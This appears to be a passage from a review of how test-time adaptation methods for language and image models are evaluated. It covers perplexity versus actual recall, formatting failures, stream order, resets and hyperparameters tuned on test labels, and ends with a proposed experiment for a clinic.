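Methods such as TLM train a model to predict its input better, which lowers its perplexity on that input. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing the model has learned what the text says takes further tests, in which the model has to use the information when the text is no longer available.

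One experiment used invented facts, such as an access code for a made-up archive. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each took one gradient step on a sentence stating the code, using a low-rank adapter. The researchers then removed the sentence and asked for the code. The average loss fell by 0.97 to 1.22 on the sentence and by 0.50 to 0.67 on the correct answer, but none of the models produced a correct code in 48 direct questions, 48 reworded ones or 48 asked after a delay.

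In one of their examples, the loss on a correct code fell from 5.29 to 4.70. If this is an average per token, the typical probability of each token rose from about 0.5% to 0.9%. Despite this improvement, the model still wrote "1234567890", because it writes the most probable token each time.

Song and colleagues then made the update stronger. They also asked unrelated questions whose answers should stay the same, a test they call locality. The table shows the results for the smallest model.

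| Gradient steps | Direct recall | Reworded recall | Delayed recall | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 141/144 |
| 4 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 0/48 | 135/144 |
| 16 | 35/48 | 26/48 | 35/48 | 14/144 |

After 16 steps the model could recall most of the codes, but it got nearly all the unrelated questions wrong. Recall was clearly lower on the reworded questions, which test whether the knowledge generalises. The experiments included no runs between 4 and 16 steps at this adapter size, so a better compromise may exist there.

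Their last test gives the model a code and later a correction, and counts a response as right only if it contains the new code without the old one. After a single step, the three models did not give either code in any of the 72 cases. When the researchers deleted the old sentence and put the correction in the prompt, the models gave only the new code in 68 cases. The clinic could make the same comparison with its new guideline on mild fever. If pasting the guideline into the prompt works better than training on it, the clinic has little reason to change the weights, unless long prompts cost too much.

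One experiment on ordinary text split 32 passages into consecutive parts and compared a model reset to its original weights before each passage with one that kept its updates from earlier passages. After the reset model took one step on the first part of a passage, its loss on the next part fell by 0.063. When the model kept its earlier updates, the loss fell by 0.384. Most of that improvement therefore came from the accumulated updates, not the passage just read. Reporting only the accumulated result would have greatly overstated how much the model learned from a single passage.

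This doesn't refute TLM, because Song and colleagues tested only one simple update on one family of models, and random codes are harder to guess than medical facts. They class TLM, SyTTA and TTRL as having evidence of adaptation to a domain or task, which is roughly what those papers claim. TLM's main results also come from answers the model wrote. The argument does weaken the support TLM draws from curves showing the perplexities of questions and reference answers falling together, because both also fell in Song and colleagues' experiment, with no correct answers.

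### Answers that the scoring program can't read

A program that scores generated answers usually looks for the answer in a fixed form, such as a letter on the last line. If adaptation changes how the model writes its answers, the program marks correct answers wrong, and the drop in score can be mistaken for lost knowledge.

Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a Python program. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given ordinary chat prompts, but most of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the format. For the IT desk, an unreadable answer is still a failure, but it's easier to fix than missing knowledge. Scoring each answer both strictly and by its content would separate formatting failures from lost knowledge.

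The same problem can exaggerate gains on the target domain, as it may have for the mathematics models that learned to present their answers in the expected form.

Degenerate text is a third kind of failure. When Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of the reasoning model OpenThinker3 with those of the model it came from, the merged model often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but the score alone couldn't show whether the model had lost facts or the ability to finish a sentence. Perplexity can even improve in such cases, because repetitive text is easy to predict. An evaluation should therefore count answers that are empty, cut off at the length limit or missing a final result.

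### The order and length of the stream

When a model carries its updates forward from one input to the next, its results depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose a test file lists 500 urgent messages and then 500 routine ones. A sorting model trained to be more certain may drift towards "urgent" during the first half, where the drift looks like an improvement because every message is urgent, and then misjudge the routine messages. Shuffling the file could hide this problem, but real messages also arrive in clusters, for instance during a flu outbreak.

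The length of a test also matters, because one that stops after a few thousand inputs may end before the adapting model collapses. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers on a long stream in which the type of image damage kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Restoring the original weights at regular intervals matched or beat these methods on every benchmark in the study.

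Resets also make measured accuracy depend on when it is tested. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy immediately after each scheduled reset, so a test just before a reset would make the method look better than a test just after it. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets when a statistic suggests that the model has drifted too far, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 points higher over streams of a million images. This method still requires choosing a drift threshold instead of a fixed interval.

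### Settings chosen with hidden labels

Researchers also have to choose the learning rate, the number of steps and any filter thresholds. If they try several values and report the one with the highest test accuracy, they have used the test labels, even though the adaptation did not use them. Stopping at peak test accuracy also uses the labels, as in the peak scores that Gao and colleagues used for part of their entropy results.

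*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the way settings are chosen matters for seven image methods on five datasets. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, for several ways of choosing them. The unadapted model scored 18.0%. MEMO lowers entropy across altered copies of one image and then resets the model.

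| How the researchers chose the settings | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using all test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy on source images after adaptation | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Accuracy on a different corrupted dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy on test images | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

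When settings are chosen using all the test labels, EATA beats Tent by 4.6 points. When they are chosen on a different dataset, EATA loses to Tent by 16.5 points and falls below the unadapted model. Access to test labels helps a method more when it has more settings to tune, which may partly explain the reversal. EATA has more settings than Tent, and the researchers tried 16 combinations for EATA but only eight for Tent.

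Choosing the run with the lowest entropy worked very badly for Tent and EATA, because it favours runs in which the classifier has collapsed. MEMO was the only method that stayed robust under every selection rule, but it gained less here and was about ten times slower. Choosing with a hundred labelled examples came within a point of the best choice in most cases. A clinic could easily get that many labels from a nurse, but it should report using them and keep those examples out of the final test.

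*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on a held-out part of one dataset and keeping them fixed for the others. This rule is fair, but the streams need to be similar in length. On another set of corrupted images, Tent scored 59.6% with settings chosen on a different dataset, compared with 53.6% unadapted. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the images ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with settings chosen the same way, although the best setting still reached 60.4%.

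### A sufficient experiment

Each existing test covers part of this. Hu and colleagues checked TLM's retention on school arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues measured SyCo's target accuracy but not its cumulative retention across successive tasks. A clinic deciding whether to adapt its model would need an experiment like the following.

The measurement starts with three versions of one model. The first never adapts, the second adapts to each message and then resets, and the third keeps its updates from one message to the next. All three receive the same stream, for example 1,500 messages about skin, then 1,500 about the heart, then another 1,500 about skin. In a second run, they receive the same messages in mixed order.

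After every 500 messages, the researchers copy the carried-forward model and freeze the copy, so that testing doesn't change the model. They give the copy a fixed set of skin and heart questions that never appear in the stream, along with source tests on software, arithmetic, instruction following and refusals. The reset version adapts to each test question, answers it and resets. The researchers also record how often each version gives an unreadable or endless answer.

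The two adapting versions take the same number of gradient steps per message. The unadapted version can use the equivalent time to, for example, generate several answers and take a vote, or read retrieved documents. The researchers choose all the settings beforehand, perhaps on labelled dental messages in a stream of the same length, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds and message orders.

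| Comparison | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Reset against unadapted, on target questions | The update makes the answer to the current message worse |
| Carried-forward against reset, on target questions | Harm builds up across messages |
| Carried-forward against unadapted, on source tests | Adaptation damages old abilities |
| Source scores at successive points | Slow forgetting or sudden collapse |
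| Skin scores before and after the heart messages | The model loses its first adaptation while making the second |
| Separate blocks against mixed messages | The result depends on the order of arrival |
| Adapted against unadapted with equal compute | The gain comes from extra computation, which the clinic could use without changing the weights |
| Fixed settings against settings tuned on target labels | The method needs labels that the clinic won't have |

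The source tests must be large enough to detect a modest loss. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 68% on 1,000 questions after adaptation. If we compare only the two averages, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall could easily be chance. If we instead compare the answers question by question, and find that the model now gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right and 40 right that it used to get wrong, the standard error is about 1 point, and chance is a much less plausible explanation.
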